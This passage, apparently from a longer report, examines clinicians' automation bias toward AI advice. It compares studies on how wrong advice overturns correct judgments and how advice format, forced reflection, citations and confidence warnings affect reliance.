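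Radiologists wouldn't necessarily do better by trusting the AI more. In the researchers' model, a person whose only mistake is to underweight the AI still benefits from seeing it. The harm comes from failing to allow for overlap, and underweighting can limit that harm. If the radiologist in the example gave the AI full weight but still treated it as independent, her estimate would be 80%, even further from the right answer. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless training can correct these mistakes, hospitals should send most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction. They studied one AI model and a few findings on chest X-rays, and they leave open whether the result applies to generative AI.

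### Counting corrections and reversals

Whether a doctor should defer more often depends on how many errors the advice corrects and how many it causes. Let *c* be the share of cases that the clinician gets right alone, and *a* the share in which the advice is right. If their errors are independent, she is wrong and the advice is right in (1 − c) × a of all cases, and she adopts the advice in a share of these equal to RAIR. She is right and the advice is wrong in c × (1 − a) of all cases, and she gives up her correct answer in a share equal to 1 − RSR. The net effect is the difference:

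gain = (1 − c) · a · RAIR − c · (1 − a) · (1 − RSR)

The invented doctor who judged 100 cases had c = 0.70, RAIR = 0.625 and RSR = 0.714, and the advice she received was right in 80% of cases. The formula gives 0.15 − 0.04 = 0.11, which matches her net gain of 11 cases out of 100.

If she kept the same habits, advice that was right in about 52% of cases would leave her accuracy unchanged. Advice can therefore help her even when it is much less accurate than she is, as long as she keeps rejecting most of the bad suggestions.

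Now suppose the hospital buys a better tool that is right in 95% of cases, and she becomes complacent. Her RSR falls to 0.30, which means she gives up a correct answer 70% of the time when the tool wrongly contradicts it.

| Per 100 cases | Advice right in 80% | Advice right in 95% |
|---|---|---|
| RSR | 71.4% | 30% |
| She is right, advice wrong | 14 | 3.5 |
| Harmful reversals | 4 | about 2.5 |
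| She is wrong, advice right | 24 | 28.5 |
| Errors corrected | 15 | about 18 |
| Errors she could have corrected | 9 | about 11 |
| Final right answers | 81 | about 85 |

A study would find that the clinician's automation bias had become much worse, because she is now more than twice as likely to accept wrong advice. Her patients would still suffer fewer harmful reversals, because the tool gives less wrong advice. Most of her remaining avoidable errors would come from rejecting correct advice. If she always followed the tool, she would get 95 right.

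The same arithmetic helps to interpret the reviews. If a clinician keeps her answer whenever she and the tool agree, but still does worse than the tool alone, she must have rejected more suggestions that would have corrected her than suggestions that would have misled her. This reasoning applies better to the radiologists than to the physicians in the 2024 trial, who may never have seen the answers that scored 92%.

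Clinicians and machines often get the same difficult cases wrong, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. If the doctor in the example and her original tool were both wrong in 12 cases rather than 6, they would disagree less often and her gain would fall from 11 to about 9. The formula also counts all errors equally. But a hospital might reasonably accept several unnecessary scans to avoid one missed cancer, in which case the number of right answers would be a poor guide.

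### When the errors fall on one group

People who worry about flawed signals object that an average can hide errors concentrated in one group of patients. Suppose the new tool is right in 95% of cases overall but only 60% for a tenth of the patients. With her new habits, the doctor would make about 11 corrections and 20 harmful reversals for every 100 patients in that group, a net loss of about 8 right answers. The other patients would gain 18 right answers per 100, so the hospital's overall figures would still look excellent. If she had kept her old RSR of 71.4%, the smaller group would have gained about 3 right answers per 100.

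Those who want clinicians to defer more can reply that the hospital should compare the tool with the care those patients would otherwise get. The loss of 8 assumes that the doctor alone is right for 70% of these patients. If she is right for only half, the same tool leads to about 5 more correct decisions per 100 patients, even when she defers more. Supporters of deference can also argue that general scepticism is a wasteful way to protect one group, because it makes doctors reject good advice for everyone else, and that it would be better to measure the tool's accuracy for each group and switch it off where it does more harm than good.

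This is a good answer when the hospital knows which patients the tool fails and has enough of their results to measure the failure. It is much less useful when nobody has identified those patients. A doctor's willingness to disagree with the tool may then be their only protection, and the hospital can't tell from the tool's average accuracy how much they need it.

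## The case that the form of the signal decides how far it steers

Whether a doctor disagrees with a piece of software may depend more on how the software displays its output than on the doctor. On this view, the same clinician could catch a model's error on one display and miss the same error on another. In *Subtle biases in AI can influence emergency decisions*, an article from MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department, the researcher Hammaad Adam said that presenting advice differently can limit the harm a biased model does, though it may not eliminate it. If he is right, hospitals can reduce the problem by changing the display, which is easier than changing how their staff think.

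A new display may help clinicians tell right advice from wrong, or it may just make them less likely to follow any of the software's advice. When the advice was right in 80% of cases, the hypothetical doctor made 15 corrections and four harmful reversals. Suppose a new display makes her change her mind half as often, regardless of whether the advice is right. She would then make 7.5 corrections and two harmful reversals, so her net gain would fall from 11 cases to 5.5. Researchers who counted only harmful reversals would miss this loss and judge the display a success.

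With a worse tool, the same display would help her. If the advice were right in only 40% of cases, she would lose about 4.5 right answers per 100 with her old habits, but only a little over two with the new display. General caution brings a clinician's results closer to what she would have achieved alone, but it can't make a harmful tool useful. For that, she would have to get better at telling when the tool is wrong.

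### Recommending an action or flagging a risk

Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, tested the effect of wording on 438 clinicians from hospitals in the US and Canada and 516 non-experts. Each participant read summaries of eight calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man having a mental-health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or call the police. The researchers advised them to call the police only if they thought the man might turn violent.

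The summaries described each man as Caucasian or African-American, and either called him Muslim or didn't mention religion. The researchers assigned these descriptions at random, so one participant might read about a white man and another about a Black Muslim man in the same emergency. Any consistent difference in how participants responded to the two men therefore had to come from the descriptions or from the AI's output in response to them.

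One group of 102 clinicians worked without AI. The other four groups had 79 to 90 clinicians each and received advice from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The researchers had trained one version to suggest calling the police much more often for African-American or Muslim men, and another to treat everyone alike. Creating the bias took only 2,000 short example sentences.

The advice also came in two forms. Some participants saw a recommendation, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". Others saw a flag, "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence", or no flag if the model would have recommended medical help.

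The table gives the clinicians' results as odds ratios. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio above 1 means clinicians were more likely to call the police. For example, if they called the police for 30% of white men, a ratio of 1.54 would mean they called the police for about 40% of Black men.

| What clinicians saw | African-American, compared with Caucasian | Muslim, compared with no religion mentioned | AI suggested police, compared with medical help |
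|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.84 | 0.85 | – |
| Recommendations from the unbiased model | 0.72 | 0.98 | 2.74 |
| Recommendations from the biased model | 1.54 | 1.49 | 2.82 |
| Flags from the unbiased model | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.57 |
| Flags from the biased model | 1.12 | 0.79 | 0.87 |

Without AI, the clinicians showed no sign of racial or religious bias. Recommendations from the biased model raised the odds of a police call by about half for both African-American and Muslim men. Clinicians who received the same model's output as flags showed no clear disparity. The non-experts showed the same pattern, and under biased recommendations their odds ratios were 1.55 for African-American men and 1.72 for Muslim men.

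The last column provides the best evidence that wording matters. The 95% confidence interval for following the biased model runs from 1.81 to 4.40 with recommendations and from 0.57 to 1.33 with flags, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The evidence that flags removed the racial disparity is weaker. With flags, the interval for African-American men runs from 0.76 to 1.65, which still includes a disparity as large as the one under recommendations.

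Flags also weakened the influence of the unbiased model, from 2.74 to 1.57, so at least part of their effect was general caution. Clinicians followed unbiased flags to some extent and apparently ignored biased ones. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model recommended calling the police so often that clinicians found it unreasonable. This is weak evidence that clinicians could tell good advice from bad, because the confidence intervals for the two kinds of flag overlap. The scenarios also had no correct answers, so nobody can work out how often clinicians rejected wrong advice or accepted right advice. Clinicians who saw biased flags made much the same decisions as those who had no AI, so a hospital could have protected patients from the biased model just as well by switching it off.

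The experiment may also have made it easy for participants to be fair, because the summaries stated the man's race outright, which could have made them more careful. The researchers concede that a name, voice or photograph might have revealed participants' own biases.

Like flags, risk scores indicate danger without prescribing a response. A hospital can change that by attaching an action to the score, as Stanford did with the deterioration index.

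### When a direct recommendation works better

Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, studied 228 US critical care physicians and found that a set of options was less safe than a single recommendation. If flags are safer because they leave more of the decision to the clinician, the set of options should have been safer.

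Patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, often need intravenous fluids and drugs called vasopressors to keep their blood pressure up. The researchers' AI system ranked combinations of the two by predicted risk of death. In the records of 6,928 patients, its recommendations appeared better overall than the original doctors' decisions, but this advantage disappeared in some kinds of complex case. The experiment used six complex cases, for which the system's advice was often poor.

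Each physician saw one randomly chosen form of advice: a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or up to three options to avoid. Each also decided one case without AI. A panel of five sepsis experts had already rated all the possible treatments for each case.

| Form of advice | Physicians who chose an optimal treatment | Result if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
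| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did much better than the recommendation itself, and significantly better than those who saw options to avoid, partly because they adapted the advice. For example, a doctor who sees a recommendation for a large volume of fluid may agree that her patient needs fluid but decide to give less. The researchers arranged the treatments on a grid by fluid volume and vasopressor dose, and measured how often physicians chose a plan next to the recommended one. When the recommendation was poor, physicians who saw it chose a neighboring plan in 38.8% of decisions, compared with 25.5% for physicians without AI. When it was good, they did so in 21.3%, compared with 48.7% without AI.

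Physicians were not this selective when they saw options. Those who saw options to consider moved toward the listed treatments about as much when the list was bad as when it was good. Those who saw options to avoid tended to obey even when the listed treatment was good. They chose the good treatment in only 4.1% of decisions, compared with 15.5% for physicians without AI.

This experiment is the clearest evidence here that the form of advice can help physicians tell good advice from bad. It assigned the form at random, and physicians with a single recommendation moved to neighbouring plans more when the advice was bad. But they also copied the exact recommendation more often than unaided physicians chose it (26.8% against 8.0%), and the increase was not clearly smaller for bad advice. They did better than physicians without AI, but not significantly. The experiment therefore supports choosing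 a single recommendation over a list of options to avoid, but it doesn't establish that showing a recommendation is better than showing nothing.

It is unclear why a direct recommendation did well here and badly in the hotline experiment. One plausible reason is that clinicians on the hotline had only two choices, so they could not partly accept a recommendation to call the police, whereas the sepsis physicians could improve a poor plan. The hotline model was also deliberately biased against particular groups, and a biased suggestion may be harder to notice than a poor treatment plan. Some of the sepsis physicians' comments suggest another explanation. One felt watched and judged, and so spent longer thinking about the patient. Others were frustrated to see conflicting options with similar confidence. Sivaraman and colleagues think that a simple recommendation left physicians more attention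 for the case itself, but only seven participants wrote that the AI had made them think harder.

The wording of a longer explanation may also sway a reader. Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, recruited 162 people online who reported having medical training or clinical experience. The participants answered questions from the US medical licensing examination, read a language model's analysis and could then change their answers. Accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%. But participants who started with the right answer changed it to a wrong one in 10.3% of cases when the model was wrong, and in 5.6% even when the model was right.

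One participant correctly judged that a patient's earwax needed no treatment because his hearing was fine, but gave up that answer after reading that the wax might be causing undiagnosed hearing loss. The mention of a possible harm seems to have outweighed the information in the case. But Cheng and colleagues could not attribute such changes to wording alone, because the analyses also differed in content. When they varied only the language, they used language models to simulate the decision-makers, so the results are weak evidence about clinicians.

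### Asking for the clinician's opinion first

A hospital can also control when the advice appears, for example by making a doctor record her own diagnosis before the software shows its answer. Researchers call measures that force this kind of reflection cognitive forcing functions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to fields such as medicine and aviation, where a checklist or a "diagnostic time-out" interrupts people before they decide.

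Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested forced reflection on 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, which provides pet healthcare. The radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 dog X-rays. Some saw the AI's findings along with the X-ray. The others had to record provisional findings before seeing the AI's, and could then revise their own.

The radiologists who made a provisional finding before seeing the AI's rarely changed it. They agreed with the AI less often than those who saw it from the start, both when it was right and when it was wrong. The AI was more accurate than they were, so they sometimes rejected right answers. But those who saw the AI from the start were only slightly more accurate, because they also accepted more of its mistakes. Going first therefore made radiologists more cautious about the AI in general, with no sign that they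 got better at telling when it was right.

Another drawback of having radiologists answer before they saw the AI's answer was that those who disagreed with the AI were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Committing to an answer may have made them more certain of it. The study had only 19 participants, though, and the researchers deliberately chose X-rays on which experts had disagreed.

Forced reflection did not improve decisions in a larger trial with a language model either. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, 2026), 70 US physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. A collaborative version of GPT-4 analysed each case, compared its diagnoses with the physician's and commented on any disagreement. Twenty-seven physicians consulted it from the start, while the other 43 first answered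 with their usual resources, then consulted it and revised or kept their answers.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Usual resources, before seeing the AI | 75% |
| AI consulted after the physician's own answer | 82% |
| AI consulted first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance, and the trial was too small to detect a difference much below ten points. Physicians who consulted the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that most affect a patient's care. This was one of several secondary comparisons in a trial the researchers call exploratory, so it needs confirmation.

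The order also affected the AI's answers. Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the model along with the case, and the model was supposed to do its own analysis before considering them. Everett and colleagues checked a sample of 58 cases. The model's list included all three of a physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had been given them, and in 3% of comparable cases when it had not. Like the models that Lopez and colleagues tested, it was partly repeating the physician's opinion.

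This makes it hard to tell how going first affected the physicians themselves. Those who went first may have received a less useful second opinion, and a better design would record the physician's answer without showing it to the model. The researchers also didn't plant any wrong advice. Among physicians who went first, seeing the AI's output raised the score for diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12, but these figures don't show how well the physicians recognised the AI's mistakes.

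Other research on forced reflection is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulation by chatbots, reports that in single decisions, making people commit to a judgment or temporarily withholding information from them reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do. But it also cites an experiment in which 373 participants judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases, and none of the three kinds of forced reflection tested reduced bias from the AI's recommendations. In the heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues, judging each recording first also did not protect participants from the failing AI.

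*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* describes earlier research in which the designs that most reduced over-reliance were often the ones users found frustrating or cumbersome. A doctor who has to type a diagnosis before every alert may start typing anything that closes the box, without doing the thinking the design was meant to force.

### Citations beside the answer

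The physicians who used CORA, the dermatology assistant, also had to answer each question before they saw its advice. Over 736 decisions, they made nearly five corrections for every harmful reversal. Chanda and colleagues then examined the role of the citations.

After seeing CORA's answer, each physician read the passages it cited and rated whether each contained enough information to support that answer. The researchers repeatedly told the physicians to judge this separately from whether they believed the answer. The table divides the cases in which only the physician or only CORA was initially right.

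| Physician's view of the citations | Physician wrong, CORA right: adopted CORA's answer | Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supports the answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians resisted wrong advice 92% of the time when they saw no support for it, but only 34.8% of the time when they thought a citation supported it, giving up a correct answer in 15 of those 23 cases. Across the whole study, 17 of the 23 harmful reversals followed wrong advice. In the other six, physicians changed a correct first answer even though CORA had agreed with it.

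A wrong answer can look well supported if it cites a passage about the right disease and drug that lacks the fact needed to answer the question. For example, a doctor might ask which dose is safe in pregnancy, and the assistant might cite a paragraph on the usual adult dose. The paragraph is accurate, and she may recognise it from a guideline she trusts, but it doesn't cover doses in pregnancy.

Paying attention to citations was still sensible. On questions rated by three physicians, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them found a supportive citation and 65.8% of the time when they did not. When physicians disagreed with CORA but thought a citation supported its answer, changing their own answers corrected 93 errors and introduced 15. Ignoring citations because they can mislead would probably have prevented far fewer errors than it left uncorrected.

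The figures for wrong advice come from only 23 decisions with apparent support and 25 without. Their 95% confidence intervals, 17.2% to 52.6% and 79.2% to 100%, do not overlap, so the difference is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

A more serious limitation is that the researchers did not randomly assign support. Physicians rated the passages after reading CORA's answer, so a physician who found the answer convincing may have rated the passages more generously. Her rating would then be a result of being persuaded, not the cause. Some wrong answers may also have been unusually plausible, with or without citations. No group saw the answers without citations, so the study can't show whether displaying citations made physicians better or worse at catching errors. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that could show this. It would pair right and wrong answers with passages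 that support them, contradict them or only share their subject, and with no passages at all.

Research on explanations suggests why citations might fail as a check on AI answers. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with a total of 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than working out the answer. A clinician can see in seconds that a cited passage is about the right drug, but deciding whether it settles the question may take as long as answering the question without the AI. The image explanations that Jabbour and colleagues tested have a similar problem, because a highlighted area shows which part of the image the model used but not whether the model interpreted it correctly.

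### Warnings about accuracy and confidence

Software can show a doctor how much to trust each piece of advice instead of leaving her to judge the evidence. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested such a warning on 72 physicians trained in using AI. They posted the trial as a preprint in June 2026, before peer review.

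Each physician evaluated six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious clinical errors into three of the six recommendations, a far higher proportion than a hospital would knowingly accept from a product in use.

The control group saw the recommendations alone. The treatment group also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical tests, and a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. According to the trial's registration, as reproduced by ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three language models would rate their confidence in each recommendation, including GPT-5.1, which had supplied it. The light would be red if their average confidence fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only if it reached 100%.

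Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the diagnoses, the findings for and against them, and the next steps. Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on average (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because the researchers assigned the warnings at random, this is good evidence that the warnings improved performance on these cases.

This result combines cases with right and wrong advice, so it doesn't yet show that the physicians got better at telling one from the other. The invented doctor, once complacent, has an RSR of only 30%. If half the advice she sees is wrong, she would correct about 9 errors and make about 25 harmful reversals over 100 cases. A warning that halved how often she changed her mind, without helping her recognise which advice was wrong, would leave her with about 8 more right answers. That is close to the improvement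 in the trial, although the trial's score also included the quality of the physicians' reasoning. If the advice were right 95% of the time, the same warning would leave her with fewer right answers.

The traffic light is more likely to produce selective caution than a general reminder that AI makes mistakes, because it changes from case to case. If it turns red mostly when the advice is wrong, the doctor can save her scepticism for the red cases. But the trial tested the light and the accuracy figure together, so it can't show which helped. The light also adds information, a further opinion from three models. The doctor might have benefited just as much if the software had used that opinion to correct the recommendation before she saw it.

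The light's value depends on whether the three models detect the error. They may easily detect a mistake researchers insert into an otherwise sound recommendation, but are less likely to detect one they would all make themselves, perhaps because of a gap in the medical literature they were trained on. The light could then be green beside wrong advice, and a doctor might take it as confirmation, much as the dermatologists seem to have done with misleading citations.

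### Does the clinician's character matter less?

These experiments show that the form of a signal matters. Supporters of this view often also claim that it matters more than who the clinician is, and there is some evidence for this. In the hotline experiment, biased recommendations influenced clinicians about as much as non-experts, and the conclusions didn't change when Adam and colleagues allowed for participants' race, gender and attitudes to the police. Years of experience made no significant difference to scores in the trial by Everett and colleagues. With CORA, 37 of the 46 physicians became more accurate and only one became less accurate, and accuracy rose on average at every level of experience.

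The researchers designed these studies to compare displays, however, and most had too few participants to show much about differences between people. Only three of the physicians who used CORA were still in training. Experience and attitudes are also only a small part of character. In the study of psychiatric cases, forced reflection was especially ineffective among participants with a low "need for cognition", psychologists' term for how much a person enjoys thinking hard. If that result holds for clinicians, a design's success may depend partly on who uses it, and forced reflection may do least for the people most inclined to accept an answer without checking it.

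The stakes can also matter. Fogliato and colleagues found that showing radiologists the AI's findings at the start had little influence on them when a finding was critical or life-threatening for the animal. The radiologists seem to have looked carefully at those findings whatever the order, so a display that steers clinicians on minor findings may have much less effect on the most serious ones.

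## How often wrong advice overturns a correct judgment

Estimates of how often clinicians abandon a correct judgment after wrong advice from a machine range from about 6% to well over half. Some of that spread reflects real differences between clinicians, tasks and machines, but much of it comes from how researchers calculate the rate. Dividing the number of reversals by all cases gives a much lower figure than dividing it by only the cases in which the advice was wrong.

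### From electrocardiograms to prescribing alerts

Electrocardiograph machines have printed suggested diagnoses for decades, so researchers could study wrong advice long before hospitals had language models. In *Computer Decision Support as a Source of Interpretation Error* (2003), Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti asked 30 residents, doctors still in specialist training, to read ten electrocardiograms (ECGs), half of them with the computer's interpretation. Residents agreed with a wrong interpretation about 68% of the time when they could see it, but they made the same mistake about 35% of the time when they couldn't, so only about half of the agreement was due to the computer.

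A wrong computer interpretation can also affect the treatment a doctor recommends without changing how the doctor interprets the ECG. Southern and Arnsten (2009), in *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, tested 105 residents on a single ECG. Of those who saw a wrong computer interpretation, 30% recommended revascularization, a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 10% of the others. The two groups did not differ in how they interpreted the ECG, so the study would have found no automation bias if it had asked only for an interpretation.

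*Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* covers 988 Swedish primary care patients whom an ECG machine diagnosed with one of these two heart rhythms. The machine was wrong for 89 of them. Doctors left 36 of the wrong diagnoses uncorrected, and 12 patients received anticoagulants inappropriately. Doctors therefore missed 40% of the machine's errors, which left less than 4% of all 988 patients with a wrong diagnosis. These figures don't show how many of the 36 traces the doctors would have misread without the machine.

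*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) is a review of early research. It covered 74 papers, according to *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, and concluded that automation bias was "a fairly robust and generic effect across research fields". *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the medical studies from that review, wrong advice overturned correct judgments at a rate of 6% to 11%. It also cites a pooled analysis in which wrong advice made a wrong clinical judgment 26% more likely. This is a relative increase, so if clinicians working unaided were wrong in 30% of cases, wrong advice would raise that to about 38%.

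Faulty alerts had much larger effects on the medical students in Lyell and colleagues' prescribing experiment, raising omission errors from 49.1% to 77.8% of scenarios and commission errors from 7.4% to 64.3%.

Correct alerts helped more than faulty ones harmed, at least for unsafe drugs. With correct alerts, students missed the unsafe drug in only 8.3% of scenarios. On that measure alone, the software would have to fail in almost 59% of scenarios before students did better without it. But correct alerts did not reduce how often students withheld safe drugs, so no benefit offset the harm from faulty alerts on that error.

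Lyell and colleagues also interrupted students with a dose calculation in some scenarios and in others gave them eight drugs to prescribe instead of three. Neither change had a significant effect on automation bias. This is evidence against the idea that clinicians follow bad advice mainly because they are distracted, although one interruption per scenario is mild for a hospital ward.

The experiment can't fully separate the two kinds of error. Every faulty scenario combined a missing alert with a false one, so a student who saw the false alert may have thought the software had found the problem and stopped looking for another.

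### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

The most alarming figures come from *Automation bias in mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten were all correct, to build trust in the system, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

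According to Sánchez, inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

The inexperienced radiologists' accuracy was 60 percentage points lower with wrong suggestions than with right ones, but some of the 79.7% they achieved with right suggestions must be due to that help. If they would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly on their own, right suggestions added about 20 points and wrong ones removed about 40. As in the drug experiments by Vinas and colleagues, nobody worked without the label, so the true split is unknown. A wrong BI-RADS category also isn't always a missed cancer, because it may be only one step from the right category.

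A smaller experiment, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), did include an unaided comparison. Ten breast-screening readers in the UK's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cases that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. These were omission errors, in which readers overlooked cancers the AI had not marked. Sánchez treats the result as preliminary because there were only ten readers and the researchers deliberately included more AI errors than readers would normally meet.

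### Pathologists and a fallible model

The pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues seems at first to contradict the mammography results. Its 28 participants, 25 of them pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. They first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI system's estimates.

Laboratories need this percentage to judge whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for a genetic test. If a pathologist overestimates it, the test may miss a mutation, and the patient may get the wrong treatment. The direct DNA sequencing that the researchers had in mind requires at least 25% tumour cells, so they counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%.

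Rosbach and colleagues used answers from a working model instead of making them up. They trained the model on one collection of breast cancer images, then applied it to images from that collection and two others. It detected cells very accurately in about half of the images and made substantial errors in the rest.

In 560 assessments with AI, participants moved to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times. They corrected 29 wrong answers and changed 38 right ones to wrong, so harmful reversals made up 7% of all assessments. Harmful changes outnumbered helpful ones even though the typical error in the estimates fell from about 14 percentage points to about 12. Moving an estimate from 5% to 15% when the truth is 20% makes it more accurate without crossing the threshold, while moving one from 24% to 26% can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

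Some of those 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI. Pathologists often disagree about tumour percentages, and the same pathologist might estimate 27% and then 23% two weeks later. No group repeated the task without AI, so the experiment can't show how many answers would have crossed the threshold anyway.

The participants assessed half of the images with a ten-second countdown. Harmful reversals happened in 19 of 280 assessments both with and without the countdown. In those cases, the answers were an average of 27.8 points from the truth with the countdown and 19.4 points without it, but there were so few cases, and the answers varied so much, that the difference could easily be due to chance.

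There is better evidence that time pressure made participants rely more on the AI in general. Their average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI's estimate) to 1 (adopting it completely). The researchers point out that a countdown poorly imitates the pressure in a working laboratory, which comes from the number of specimens waiting.

### Trained physicians and a language model's errors

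Before their trial of accuracy warnings, Qazi and colleagues tested whether physicians trained in AI would catch a language model's mistakes. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers. The physicians had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) if they wished. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, called for subtle errors that a trained doctor could still identify.

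*NEJM AI* published the trial in 2026. The preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gives these results:

| | Advice without errors | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Cases with the right diagnosis listed first | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

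These averages cover all six cases, including the three in which both groups received sound advice. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, physicians in the second group listed the right diagnosis first in about 62% of those cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on physicians who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

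The trial has the same limitation as the mammography experiment. Both groups had access to AI, so the difference between them combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of help from right advice. For example, a physician who would miss a diagnosis alone or with flawed advice, but make it with sound advice, adds to that difference even though the flawed advice did not overturn a correct judgment.

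### One scale for the results

To allow comparison, the table gives the share of correct judgments lost in each experiment when the advice was wrong. This is the drop in correct judgments divided by the starting figure. In the prescribing experiment, for example, students noticed the unsafe drug in 50.9% of scenarios without alerts and 22.2% with faulty ones, so they lost 28.7 of 50.9 percentage points, or 56%.

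| Experiment | Share of advice that was wrong | Comparison | Correct judgments | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyell and colleagues: 120 students, noticing an unsafe drug | 3 of 6 scenarios with alerts | Same students without alerts | 50.9% → 22.2% | 56% |
| Same experiment, prescribing a safe drug | 3 of 6 scenarios with alerts | Same students without alerts | 92.6% → 35.7% | 61% |
| Dratsch and colleagues: inexperienced radiologists, rating mammograms | 12 of last 40 | Same radiologists with right suggestions | 79.7% → 19.8% | Up to 75% |
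| Same experiment, very experienced radiologists | 12 of last 40 | Same radiologists with right suggestions | 82.3% → 45.5% | Up to 45% |
| Taib and colleagues: 10 readers, finding cancers that the AI missed | Deliberately high | Same readers without AI | 71% → 39% | 45% |
| Qazi and colleagues: 44 physicians, diagnosing written cases | 3 of 6 for one group | Other physicians with right advice | 90.5% → about 62% | Up to about 32% |
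| Rosbach and colleagues: 28 pathology experts, estimating tumour cells | Substantial errors in about half of the images | Same experts two weeks earlier | 38 of 560 changed from right to wrong | Not comparable |

"Up to" marks the experiments that compared wrong advice with right advice, which probably exaggerates the loss. Even so, wrong advice seems to have overturned between a third and three-quarters of the judgments clinicians would otherwise have got right. The physicians using CORA gave up 17 of the 48 correct answers that its advice contradicted (35%), which is near the bottom of that range. Those 17 reversals were only about 2% of their 736 decisions.

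The 7% from the pathology experiment is a figure of this second sort. Its 560 assessments include cases where no harmful reversal was possible, because the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong. If the AI fell on the wrong side of the threshold for five of the 20 images, and 80% of the experts' unaided assessments of those images were correct, they would have had 112 correct answers to lose. Their 38 reversals would be 34% of the possible ones. If the AI was wrong for ten images, the figure would be 17% at the same accuracy.

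In the mammography study, 30% of the last 40 suggestions were wrong, so wrong suggestions overturned a correct judgment in at most 18% of those 40 readings for inexperienced radiologists and 11% for very experienced ones. Both shares are higher than 7%, but much closer to it than a fall from 80% to 20% suggests.

The agreement between the 7% and the 6% to 11% in the older studies is therefore less informative than it looks. A rate over all cases depends on how often the tool is wrong, so if their tools had different error rates, two studies could both find 7% even though clinicians were careful in one and careless in the other.

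### Why the rates still differ

After this conversion, the inexperienced radiologists still lost about twice as many correct judgments as the physicians using CORA. One likely reason is that the physicians had to commit to an answer just before they saw the advice, whereas the radiologists saw the suggestion with the mammogram.

The pathologists also gave an answer first, but they did so two weeks before seeing the AI's estimate. Most had probably forgotten their answer by then, so they had no fresh answer to defend. This makes the method a good way to find out what advice changes, because researchers can record a clinician's unaided judgment without turning the experiment into a test of forced reflection.

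Trust probably explains some of the remaining difference. The radiologists had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row, and the students in the prescribing experiment had watched a video of the alerts working properly. The pathologists used a model that often made mistakes, and they could see some of these because the screen marked the cells the model had detected. Even so, their answers moved towards the AI's estimate whether or not it was better than their own, though they moved less when it was worse.

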